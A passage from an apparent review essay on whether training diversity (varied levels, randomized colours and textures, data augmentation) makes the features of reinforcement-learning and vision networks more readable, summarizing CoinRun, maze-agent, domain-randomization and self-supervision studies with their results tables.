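That 52.5% rating is also why readability seems to fall between 100 and 300 levels. The other three ratings at 100 levels average only 9%, so the fall is probably noise. Increasing the number of levels from 30,000 to 100,000 raised one researcher's ratings of both networks and lowered the other researcher's, so there is no sign of further improvement.

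Readability and generalization rose at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of new levels rose 11 points while readability stayed flat. Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, completion rose only 9 points while readability rose 50. This needs explaining if general features are the readable ones. Perhaps an agent can improve on new levels by learning many shortcuts that each work fairly often, and its features become clean enough to label only once most of those shortcuts are gone. The raters may also have been unable to tell bad features from slightly better ones.

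In the later Procgen version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues estimated the minimum score by training an agent on blank screens, and the agent scored half the maximum. The two versions differ, but this score suggests that an agent may not need very good object detectors to complete 63% of new levels.

Cutting the number of levels also increases repetition. In the original CoinRun experiments, an agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them in 256 million time steps. With 100 levels and episodes of similar length, it would play each one about 20,000 times. Some of the unreadable features could therefore come from overtraining on the same screens. Comparing networks at several points during training would help separate the effect of repetition from that of low variety.

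Using the value function may also have made small training sets look worse. The networks trained on 100 levels had apparently memorized how many steps were left in a level, using features that focused on irrelevant background objects. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose an action based only on whether the current part is defective, but predicting its future reward also requires the number of parts left, which depends on the level.

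Garcin and colleagues found the same difference in Procgen agents. They trained one network to choose actions and a separate one to predict value, then estimated how much information each network's features carried about which training level was on the screen. The value network carried 35% more of this information than a single shared network, and the action network carried 20% less. The CoinRun agent used a shared network, and raters judged its features partly by their effect on the predicted value. Rating them by their effect on the agent's actions might have given higher scores at 100 levels.

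### How the architecture affects which layer is readable

Hilton and colleagues chose their architecture partly to make the agent easier to interpret. They started from IMPALA, a deeper network common in this research, and removed its residual connections, which let information skip layers. They also cut its convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the previously scattered object features in layer 2b.

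This is a problem for any claim about which layer becomes readable. Rating eight features from one layer of the 12-layer network would probably have given a lower score, even with the same training levels. The object detectors of the smaller network may have ended up in layer 2b partly because few other layers could hold them. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about levels of abstraction and doesn't predict a particular layer. But it does mean we can't safely predict that the middle layers of a different network will be readable.

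A larger maze-solving agent gives some idea of what happens without these changes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers and residual connections, which had trained to find a piece of cheese in 100,000 procedurally generated mazes. The paper looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that responded at the position of the cheese.

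To test these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze and checked the agent's choice at the point where the path to the cheese split off from the path to the top right corner. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value was often enough to send the agent towards the matching spot in the maze.

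So varied layouts can also produce readable object features in a deep residual network. But the features were again redundant and incomplete. Moving the actual cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so Mini and colleagues concluded that other, unidentified mechanisms also tracked the cheese.

The maze agent also complicates the "only if" half of the hypothesis. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner, and the agent still sometimes headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Yet the 11 channels tracked the cheese in other parts of the maze. A likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so a cheese detector learned in one corner works everywhere. The architecture here provided some of the generality that, under the hypothesis, should come from varied data.

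The 11 channels come from one of 15 networks that differed only in the size of the region where the cheese could appear, from a single square up to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues compared the networks' behaviour but looked for channels mainly in one. Repeating the search in the others would show whether more varied cheese positions lead to clearer cheese channels.

Linear probes would not have shown where the readable features were. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained probes on a variant of the IMPALA network to detect whether there was cheese on one fixed square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. The F1 score was 99.88 after the first convolution and at least as high after every later block of convolutional layers, so the first layer would have seemed as good a place to look as the middle. The test is easy because a probe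 only has to check that square for the cheese's colours.

How many levels a training set needs to be diverse enough also depends on the agent's architecture. In the original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues compared IMPALA with a simpler network that has three convolutional layers. With 2,000 training levels, IMPALA completed 90.9% of new levels and the simpler network completed 75.6%. Even with 16,000 training levels, the simpler network completed only 87.6%.

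### Level counts in other games

The number of levels an agent needs varies a lot between games. Besides CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues tested a game of random mazes in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. With IMPALA-based agents in both games, they found:

| Training levels | New CoinRun levels completed | New mazes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 68.1% |
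| 2,000 | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| 4,000 | 95.9% | 77.8% |
| 8,000 | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | not tested | 97.7% |

The maze agents needed about eight times as many levels to pass 97%, even though mazes look simpler than CoinRun levels. This may be partly because the maze agents also had to remember where they had been. A training set with enough levels to give readable features in CoinRun could have too few for another game.

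More levels can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels. With 1,600 training levels the score fell to 10.4, and with about 410,000 it rose to 15.2. The agents could probably memorize 100 levels but not 1,600, and only learned more general skills when there were many more. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to agents learning skills on easy levels that they can use on harder ones. They found the same rise in many of the Procgen games.

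In another Procgen experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving on to the next level only after finishing the last. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general. Variety depends on which levels the agent plays and how often, so an environment with many levels can still offer little of it. For example, an agent that keeps failing at level 15 never reaches level 16.

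How often agents train on each level affects their features, even when the set of levels stays the same. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) studied Procgen agents trained on 200 levels. When the agents practised all levels equally often, a linear classifier identified the current level from their features 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Two methods that adjusted how often each level came up reduced this to 34% and 23%, and methods with lower classifier accuracy also had smaller generalization gaps.

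This is a useful check for memorized layouts, and it takes much less work than asking people to rate features. It doesn't measure readability, though, because a perfectly clear map of where the saws are would also help a classifier recognize the level.

Changing the number of Procgen levels doesn't isolate the effect of layout either, because the generator also picks the graphics and backgrounds. In a game with five backgrounds, 100 random levels would show each one about 20 times, so adding levels would mostly add layouts. If the game had hundreds of backgrounds, adding levels would also add a lot of visual variety. The original CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, so Hilton and colleagues' experiment tests layout better than the same experiment would in some of the other games.

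These agents all learned from scratch, and varied layouts may matter less for a model that already has general abilities. *Witness* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve an existing base model on puzzle games with fixed levels, then tested it on new layouts of four of the games, with the same rules. The gains carried over, and the gap between familiar and new layouts did not grow with training. The researchers concluded that they could concentrate on varying the rules rather than the levels. A plausible reason for the result is that the model already had general features before this training, but the experiment measured only performance.

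### Readable groups of screens in Procgen agents

Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for readable structure in Procgen agents at a higher level than objects. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, they tested whether an agent's network groups screens by what is happening in the game. They added a small module, trained together with the agent, that compresses the network's features for each screen to a point on a plane and assigns the point to one of eight clusters.

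In Ninja, a platform game, one cluster contained screens where the agent walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one. Another contained screens where it approaches the mushroom at the end of the level. Fifteen people each watched clips from the clusters for two of three games and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the clips in a cluster consistently showed the same skill was 4.24 for Jumper, 4.10 for FruitBot and 4.30 for Ninja. The raters also mostly agreed that the clips matched the written descriptions and helped them understand the agent's decisions.

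Zhang and colleagues also compared trained and untrained networks on 50,000 screens:

| Game | Chance of changing cluster at the next screen, untrained | Trained | Average pixel distance within a cluster, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 28% | 11% | 77 | 100 |
| Jumper | 58% | 22% | 105 | 110 |
| Ninja | 27% | 27% | 88 | 142 |

In FruitBot and Jumper, the trained networks stayed in the same cluster for longer, as expected if each cluster is a skill that takes several steps. Screens in the same cluster also looked less alike after training, which suggests that the clusters depend on more than appearance. However, random clusters would also contain screens that look different, so the human ratings are needed to show that the clusters make sense. The study reports no ratings for an untrained network, and people may agree with a reasonable description of almost any set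 of clips.

These results seem to conflict with what Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun's later layers. The rules of Ninja and Jumper are as fixed as CoinRun's, yet people could interpret clusters of screens that correspond to skills. But interpretable clusters don't imply readable features, because a network could place similar situations close together while every individual channel remained a confusing mixture. The added module also makes the clusters tighter, and the researchers' plot of an ordinary agent's features showed no clear clusters. Late layers in games with varied layouts may contain more readable structure than channel-by-channel inspection shows, but some of the structure here comes from the method.

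A sensible description of a cluster can also be wrong about what the network is detecting. In Jumper, the agent has to find a carrot, and a dial on the screen shows the carrot's direction and distance. The screens in one cluster seemed to show the agent touching a carrot below it. When the researchers erased the carrot from one of these screens, the screen stayed in the same cluster, so the network was probably relying on the dial. The dial matches the carrot's position in every level, no matter how much the layout varies.

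Zhang and colleagues trained only on the full range of levels, so their study can't show whether the clusters depend on layout diversity. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the CoinRun level-count ratings, successful or failed. A repeat would take fairly little work, because Hilton and colleagues released the networks for each number of levels, along with the interfaces for viewing their features. New raters could judge the features without knowing which network they came from. Applying the weight edits to the same networks would show whether the features that people couldn't read at 100 levels still had specific effects on the agent's play.

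## Varying colours and textures

If the diversity hypothesis is right, varying CoinRun's handful of graphics should make the agent's early layers readable too. Many researchers have varied colours and textures, usually to prepare a robot trained in a simulator for a real camera, and have learned a lot about how this affects performance. Few looked at features, and two studies that did, both from 2019, seem to contradict each other.

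### CoinRun with generated graphics

The CoinRun team retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites. They also tried adding noise to the screen, either independently for each pixel or with neighbouring pixels changing together. Gradient-based visualizations of the retrained agents were as unreadable as before.

This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the team reported nothing else about these agents' features, such as ratings, dataset examples or weight edits. Gradient-based visualization had already missed the original agent's features for coins and saws, so it could have missed readable features in the retrained agents too.

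The team suspected that CoinRun demands too little of an agent's vision. Even with generated sprites, an agent might tell a coin from a saw by a few pixels, and so gain nothing from better edge or texture features. They suggested that researchers may have to judge diversity against what the task requires. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to use, because it is harder for a designer to identify the shortcuts an environment allows than to count its sprites.

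### Robot arms among changing surfaces

Dai and colleagues trained agents with and without domain randomization and compared them layer by layer. Each agent moved a simulated robot arm, either a Fetch or a Jaco, towards a red ball, guided by a small camera image, and earned a reward only for reaching it. In the Fetch task, the ball lay on a table and the agent controlled the position of the hand. The Jaco task was harder because the ball could be anywhere in a 40 cm wide block of space and the agent had to set the speeds of six joints.

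Half of the agents also received joint readings (the positions, angles and speeds of the arm's joints). For half of the agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of the robot, table, floor and background at every time step, while the ball stayed red. There were 40 agents in total, with five random seeds for each combination of conditions. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer that combined information from the whole image, and a memory layer that carried information from one time step to the next.

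In the first layer, gradient-based visualization produced simple, colourful patterns for the agents trained without randomization and higher-contrast, more edge-like patterns for those trained with it. A plausible reason is that a filter that compares neighbouring pixels can find the edge of the table in most colour schemes, whereas one that responds to a green floor is useless if the floor keeps changing colour.

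To measure how spatially ordered the filters were, Dai and colleagues broke each one down into waves of different widths and directions, using a Fourier transform. They calculated the share *p* of the filter's power in each wave, and from these shares the spectral entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log p(u,v)$$

Here *u* and *v* identify the wave. A filter of regular stripes has nearly all its power in one or two waves, so its entropy is low. Random weights spread their power more evenly, and the entropy of an 8 by 8 filter can be as high as log 64, or about 4.2. A filter that responds to a single bright dot also has high entropy, so the measure can miss filters that people would find easy to read.

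Randomization lowered the filters' entropy, mainly in the first layer. The share of filters below any given entropy differed between the two groups of agents by at most 25 percentage points in the first layer and 4 in the second. For the sum of a filter's absolute weights, the largest difference was 7 points in the first layer and 29 in the second, where randomization made the weights larger. Filters from the same network aren't independent, and each group had only 20 networks, so the study's very small p-values probably overstate how certain these differences are.

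In the second layer, visualizations for the randomized agents looked like the ball, red with blue-green around it. These features seem readable, but the diversity hypothesis doesn't obviously predict them, because the ball's colour was one of the few things that never changed. Randomizing almost everything else probably made red the most reliable cue in the image. Variation in the surroundings may sharpen a feature for something that stays the same.

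The Fetch agents trained without randomization had many plain red filters in the second layer. "Red" is easy to describe, and responding to it makes sense when the target is red, so these agents had a readable feature even though the colours in their training did not vary. Labelling that feature "ball" would be wrong, because when Dai and colleagues added a red cube to the scene, the unrandomized agents with joint readings reached the ball in only 24% of trials, compared with 96% for the randomized ones.

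Even the randomized agents seem to have relied partly on colour. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agent of each kind with the cube in nine different places. The randomized agents reached the ball in 41–50% of trials, and the others in 18–44%.

Visualizations also did not reveal some features that affected performance. In a randomized Jaco agent, the visualization of one first-layer filter was almost black, as if the filter did nothing, but removing the filter lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

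### More overlap, more memory and an unexpected failure

Dai and colleagues then calculated entanglement scores, for which higher values suggest invariance to the visual conditions. The conditions included an extra object near the ball, dim lighting, image noise, a reflective surface and a shifted camera. Randomization raised the score at every layer, though by very different amounts:

| Agent | First convolutional layer | Fully connected layer | Memory layer |
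|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera only | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.92 |
| Fetch, with joint readings | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera only | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Jaco, with joint readings | 0.11 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 1.21 | 0.66 → 1.37 |

Even the highest score is far below the score for complete overlap, which would be about log 7, or 1.95, if the seven conditions in the study's plots of these activations were equally common. Activations for images with noise or changed lighting remained the most separate from those for normal images. Training had varied neither noise nor lighting, and under dim lighting the randomized Jaco agents with joint readings did worse than the unrandomized ones (44% against 59%).

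Overlap isn't always good for the agent, either. In the plots for Jaco agents with joint readings, the activations for a shifted camera overlapped with the normal ones, yet shifting the camera cut the randomized agents' success from 99% to 36%. Perhaps the network processed the shifted image as a normal one, and the arm reached for the wrong place. An agent should be invariant to the table's colour but not to the camera's position, yet invariance to either improves the entanglement score.

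Randomization also made the agents rely more on memory. When Dai and colleagues fixed the memory at its average value, every group of unrandomized agents still succeeded in over 91% of trials. Among the randomized agents, success fell from 98% to 66% for Fetch with only the camera, and from 99% to 75% for Jaco with joint readings. This is probably because the surfaces changed at every time step, so combining several images helped the agents separate the ball from the changing colours. Relying on memory could make an agent harder to interpret even if its filters are more orderly, because a single image is no longer enough to explain what the agent does. The CoinRun team used a network without memory to avoid this problem.

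In some agents, varying the robot's appearance may also have removed a visual feature instead of making it more general. When Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible, almost every agent failed, which suggests that they located the arm by sight. But the randomized Jaco agents with joint readings still succeeded in 92% of trials. The changing colours made the arm harder to recognize, and the joint readings already gave its position, so these agents gained little from locating it by sight.

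The Jaco agents trained with randomization and without joint readings did almost perfectly on randomized images but succeeded in only 65% of trials on the simulator's plain, unrandomized graphics. This was the most surprising result, because the plain graphics should have been an easy special case of the random ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that these agents had overfitted to the random graphics. The gap remained when the colours changed only once per episode, so the constant flicker wasn't the cause. The gap disappeared when the agents had joint readings.

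These agents also had the smallest increases in entanglement in the later layers, from 0.52 to 0.55 and from 0.68 to 0.73. Their first layer became much more invariant, but little of this invariance seems to have reached the layers that determine the action. With only four kinds of agent to compare, this could be a coincidence.

### A cart-pole agent that kept colours apart

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Slaoui, Clements and colleagues tested invariance to the randomized colours themselves and found much less. Their main task was cart-pole, in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The simulator picked a background colour at the start of each episode, drawn in the main test from half of all possible colours. The background has no effect on how the pole moves, so an ideal agent would ignore it.

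After training, they redrew the scenes from one episode with different backgrounds and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. They plotted these in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. For the agent trained on random colours, the points for pink and green backgrounds formed separate groups, even though the carts and poles were identical. An agent trained only on very dark and very light backgrounds also separated the two.

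Slaoui and colleagues removed the split by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\big\|f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\big\|^2$$

The first term is the usual objective for earning reward. In the second, *s* is a screen with a white background, *φ*(*s*) is the same screen in a random colour, *f* gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If a white screen gives the activations (2, 1) and its green version gives (2, 4), the squared difference is 9, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The first term prevents the network from removing the penalty by giving the same activations for every screen, because it then couldn't balance the pole.

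They justify the penalty with a limit on how much an agent's expected total reward *η* can differ between two colour schemes:

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|_\infty$$

Here *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward per step, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and *K* measures how strongly the action probabilities can change with the image. Reducing *K* reduces the worst possible difference. But the limit is very loose. With *γ* = 0.99, it rules out no difference in scores once the action probabilities can differ by more than about one percentage point. It also applies to scores, so an agent could satisfy it without readable features.

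In the experiments, the penalized agent produced overlapping points for pink and green, and its scores were more even across backgrounds. Slaoui and colleagues also measured how much the predicted value of the same scene varied with the background colour. Averaged over 10 training seeds, the standard deviation was 10.1 for an agent trained only on white, 6.2 for the randomized agent and 3.7 for the penalized one.

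The penalized agent played only on a white background, but the penalty also exposed its network to screens recoloured within the same range as the randomized agent's. Similar variety in colour therefore led to different representations because the training objectives used it differently. The penalty supplies the information that two screens show the same situation. With ordinary randomization, the network has to learn this from rewards, and it can earn high rewards without learning it.

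An agent can learn different solutions for inputs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, because the reward doesn't favour consistency when the solutions are equally good. In a small grid game, two paths to the goal were equally good, and each observation included a number, either 5 or −5, that had no effect on the game. Agents trained on both numbers took the same path for both with a probability of 86%, so some had learned a separate path for each. With the penalty, the probability was 100%.

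When Slaoui and colleagues tested the cart-pole agents on greys darker than any in their training, both the randomized and the penalized agents did badly, so the penalty doesn't produce invariance to colour in general. A designer who wants the features to work in a dark room still has to include dark rooms in the training images.

### How both results could be right

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared randomized agents with. Dai and colleagues found that randomized agents were more invariant than unrandomized ones. Slaoui and colleagues emphasized the comparison with their penalized agent, which was more invariant than the randomized one. Where they included an agent trained only on white, randomization reduced the spread of predicted values from 10.1 to 6.2, which agrees with Dai and colleagues. Some of that reduction might only reflect lower values overall, because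 the randomized agent also played worse.

The studies also tested different kinds of change. Most of the conditions used for the entanglement scores, such as noise and a shifted camera, were outside the robot agents' training range, while the cart-pole plots compared colours from inside the training range. Both results could hold for the same agent, because a network could become less sensitive to extra objects and reflections while still encoding the background colour.

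The difference in layers doesn't explain the conflicting results. Slaoui and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer, and Dai and colleagues generally found the highest entanglement scores in late layers. If depth alone explained the conflict, the cart-pole agent's last hidden layer should have been a good place to find invariance.

How the studies measured overlap matters more. Suppose one direction in a layer tracks the pole's angle and ranges from 0 to 100, while another is 0 for pink backgrounds and 1 for green. On a plot, the two colours can seem to overlap almost completely, because a difference of 1 is tiny next to the range of angles. A classifier that uses the second direction can still tell them apart every time. Dai and colleagues calculated their overlap scores after flattening the activations with t-SNE, so a high score doesn't show that the network had discarded the information.

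Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found this combination in much newer robot networks. They trained robots to imitate 50 human demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones for each of three tasks, such as hanging up a mug. With a suitable mix of real and simulated data, the image features from the two sources overlapped in plots of a late layer, but a small classifier trained on that layer could still tell the two apart with nearly 100% accuracy.

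The overlap between the two sources' features and the remaining difference both seemed useful. In most settings, robots succeeded more often when the features overlapped more, and training the network to separate them lowered average success from 52% to 47% in a simulated test. But when the two sources looked alike and differed in physics, more overlap could coincide with lower success. The best method gave the network an explicit label for the source and trained the rest of its features to overlap. On the real robot, this raised the average from 15.3 to 21 successes in 30 attempts, counting only the best data mix for each task.

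These networks were trained on images from two sources, not on randomized colours, so this work doesn't directly repeat either 2019 study. Keeping the sources apart could also help these networks, because real and simulated objects can require slightly different movements, whereas keeping track of the background wouldn't help a cart-pole agent. Lei and colleagues add that they studied how the two sets of representations relate to each other and didn't establish what they contain.

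Differences between the tasks could explain some of the rest. The ball in the robot tasks was always red and the lighting on it never changed, so its appearance was a fairly steady cue. In cart-pole, the background affects every outline. A filter that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's gives zero on any plain background, but at the edge of a black object it gives 1 when the background is white and only 0.2 when it is dark grey. Later layers have to correct for the weaker signal, and a separate solution for each colour might be easier to learn than a general correction.

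The training algorithm could also matter. The cart-pole network learned to predict the value of each action, while the robot networks learned both a policy and a value function. The randomized cart-pole agent scored better on some background colours than on others, so it would have to take the colour into account to predict its future reward accurately. Its separate groups may partly reflect this uneven skill. It also learned more slowly than the other agents, and longer training might have brought the groups together.

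Nobody has tested these explanations against each other in the two original tasks. An experiment to do so would need to train both kinds of agent with the same algorithm, apply the same score at every layer, and use colours from both inside and outside the training range. The camera-only Jaco agents' 65% success rate on plain graphics would still need a separate explanation, because the differences between the studies don't account for failures on images that should have been easy.

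### Texture counts and success rates

In the original domain randomization study, Tobin and colleagues trained an object-locating network on 10,000 simulated images and limited the number of texture sets. Errors on real photographs rose significantly with fewer than 1,000 sets. With 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images was no better than training on 1,000, so new object positions added little when the textures were repeated. However, the lighting changed along with the textures, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

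They also removed other parts of the method one at a time, using 20,000 training images. The average errors on real photographs, in centimetres, were:

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving other objects out of the training images hardly affected the error when the target was alone in the photograph, but made it about four times as large when the photograph contained clutter. Varying textures can't train a network to tell the target's shape from another. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) similarly found that training with extra objects mattered more than training with varied textures for estimating an object's position, and that using both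 gave the lowest errors.

Graphics have improved since then, and the benefits of variety have held up. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors using a camera. They varied the textures and the lighting in training and tested each version in simulation on doors it had not seen:

| Surfaces in training | Lighting varied | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar |
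|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | No | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Random solid colours | Yes | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 10% of the textures | No | 58.3% | 50.8% | 76.7% |
| 10% of the textures | Yes | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| All textures | No | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All textures | Yes | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Solid colours with varied lighting provided most of the improvement over plain grey. When the lighting varied, using ten times as many textures added only 3 to 8 percentage points. For pulling a door open, a tenth of the textures with varied lighting did much better than all the textures with fixed lighting.

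Results on lighting differ between tasks. In *VLK* (2026), varied lighting raised a humanoid robot's success at walking from 41% to 87%, while varying only the camera raised it to 48%. But *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found that varied lighting didn't reduce the error in locating a cube in real photographs, but the choice of textures affected it. The walking test changed the lighting, which probably explains much of the difference, because variation in training helps most when the test varies in the same way.

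Extra variety can also be too much for a small dataset. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) tested robot policies on unfamiliar table textures. Training on random backgrounds improved success on all three tasks with 1,000 demonstrations per task, but had mixed effects with 100. Slaoui and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a car-racing game, where agents trained on the full range of background colours failed to learn the task at all. If an agent fails because its environment varies too much, its features provide little evidence for or against the diversity hypothesis.

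### Readability remains untested

None of these comparisons measured whether varied colours and textures make features more readable. Tobin and colleagues reported errors in centimetres, and Xue and colleagues compared success rates. Slaoui and colleagues measured differences between representations, which can shrink without any channel becoming easier to describe. Dai and colleagues came closest, but they interpreted the visualizations on their own, without independent raters who didn't know how each agent had trained. They also removed individual channels to see how much success fell, but didn't check whether removing a channel labelled "ball" changed the agent's response to the ball and little else.

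The evidence does support the narrower claim that varied surfaces make early filters more edge-like and orderly. It is debatable whether this makes them more readable, since "red" is at least as easy to understand as "edge". But a label like "edge of the table" is more likely to remain correct when the table changes colour. Raters would notice this only if they saw the features on images with new colours, so a test on each agent's own training images could miss the main benefit.

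*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) offers a method for a better test. It applied a sparse autoencoder to a robot policy that follows written instructions. Many of the features kept the same meaning in episodes the autoencoder hadn't trained on, and people could name them. For example, some became active as the gripper was about to close on a bowl. Applying the method to policies that differ only in their training textures, with the same test images for each, would show whether the number of features people can name rises with the success rate.

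## Using data augmentation in place of new environments

Repainting the surfaces in a simulator requires access to its code. Data augmentation needs only the images, so it is often the easiest way to add variety. How well it replaces new environments depends on the layer. Transformed copies of one picture can train a network's first layer about as well as a million photographs, but they are a poor substitute in later layers.

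### One picture instead of a million

In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) showed this by replacing ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same number of transformed copies of one picture. Only the variety of the training images changed. To make each copy, they rotated the picture by up to 35 degrees and cut out a random patch, sometimes as small as a thousandth of the picture's area. They then changed the patch's colours and contrast and enlarged it.

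The network had five convolutional layers and learned without labels, by one of three methods. BiGAN trains it to recover the numbers from which a second network would generate an image, RotNet trains it to predict which way up an image is, and DeepCluster trains it to predict which group an image belongs to, where an algorithm forms the groups from the network's own features. Asano and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the ImageNet class. They first reduced each layer's output to between 9,216 and 9,600 numbers, so differences in width hardly affect the comparison. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent.

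| Training method | Different images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Labels | 1.28 million | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| BiGAN | 1.28 million | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN | 1 | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| RotNet | 1.28 million | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
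| RotNet | 1,000 | 21.0 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| RotNet | 1 | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |

In the first layer, BiGAN trained on one picture scored slightly higher than a network trained with labels on all the photographs (20.4 against 19.3). In the fifth layer, BiGAN scored 16.0, barely better than random weights, while the network trained with labels scored 50.5.

That last comparison exaggerates the importance of new images, because the better network was also trained with labels. BiGAN, trained on every image without labels, scored only 28.0 in the fifth layer, so new images account for 12 points of the 34.5-point gap, and the labels and training method account for the rest. RotNet shows more clearly how many images the fifth layer needs. Ten images were hardly better than one, while 1,000 closed about half of the gap between one image and the full dataset.

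The likely reason is that a detailed photograph contains thousands of different edges, corners and textures but only a few objects. It can therefore be diverse at a low level of abstraction but not at a higher one, as the diversity hypothesis requires. The choice of picture mattered little. With DeepCluster, a photograph of mostly sky and sea did nearly as well in the first layer as a more crowded one.

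Asano and colleagues also tested the early layers by keeping the first two fixed and training the rest of the network on the labelled photographs. The network classified 52.5% of images correctly when DeepCluster had trained the fixed layers on one picture, 42.6% when they had random weights, and 59.4% when the whole network was trained with labels. One picture was therefore enough to train useful early layers, but they were not quite as good as layers trained for the task.

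### Which transformations help at which layers

Asano and colleagues also tried the transformations separately. They trained a smaller BiGAN-like network on copies of one drawing and used probes to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes:

| Transformations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 47.8 |
| Colour changes | 58.9 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 49.8 |
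| Rotation | 61.4 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| Scaling | 67.9 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 59.1 |
| Colour changes and scaling | 68.1 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 62.4 |
| All three | 68.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 63.5 |
| None, with labels and 50,000 photographs | 66.5 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 75.9 |

Scaling added at least 10 points at every layer, while colour changes alone added 1 to 3. Scaling probably helped so much because it enlarges random patches, which also shows the network many different parts of the drawing. Some of its benefit may therefore come from new content.

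Varying a property in the training images didn't always improve the layer that handles that property. When the images already varied in scale, adding colour changes raised the first layer's score by 0.2 points and the fourth layer's by 3.3. This may be because an early layer has to detect colour differences to find edges, whereas a late layer benefits from ignoring them. Rotation, by contrast, added 3.5 points in the first layer and nothing in the fourth.

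These scores measure how useful a layer is for classification, not how readable its features are. Even a layer with random weights scored 57.8 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, first layers trained on the same photograph with BiGAN and DeepCluster had nearly equal scores (20.4 and 20.7), but their filters looked different. BiGAN's included many edge detectors, while DeepCluster's included many similar dots. A person would probably find the edge detectors easier to describe, but the scores don't reflect this difference.

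### What stays the same is what the network keeps

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what a network learns when it has to give matching activations for two versions of an image. They suppose that a function *f* produces each image from a list of properties. Some of these, the content *c*, stay the same under augmentation. The others, the style *s*, can change:

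$$x=f(c,s),\qquad \tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$$

The names don't imply anything about importance. If the augmentation changes colours, colour is style, even for someone who wants to tell ripe fruit from unripe. Training looks for a network *g* that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x))$$

The first term is small when both versions give the same activations. On its own, this term would allow the network to give the same output for every image. The second term prevents this by rewarding entropy *H*, which is high when the outputs spread evenly over their range.

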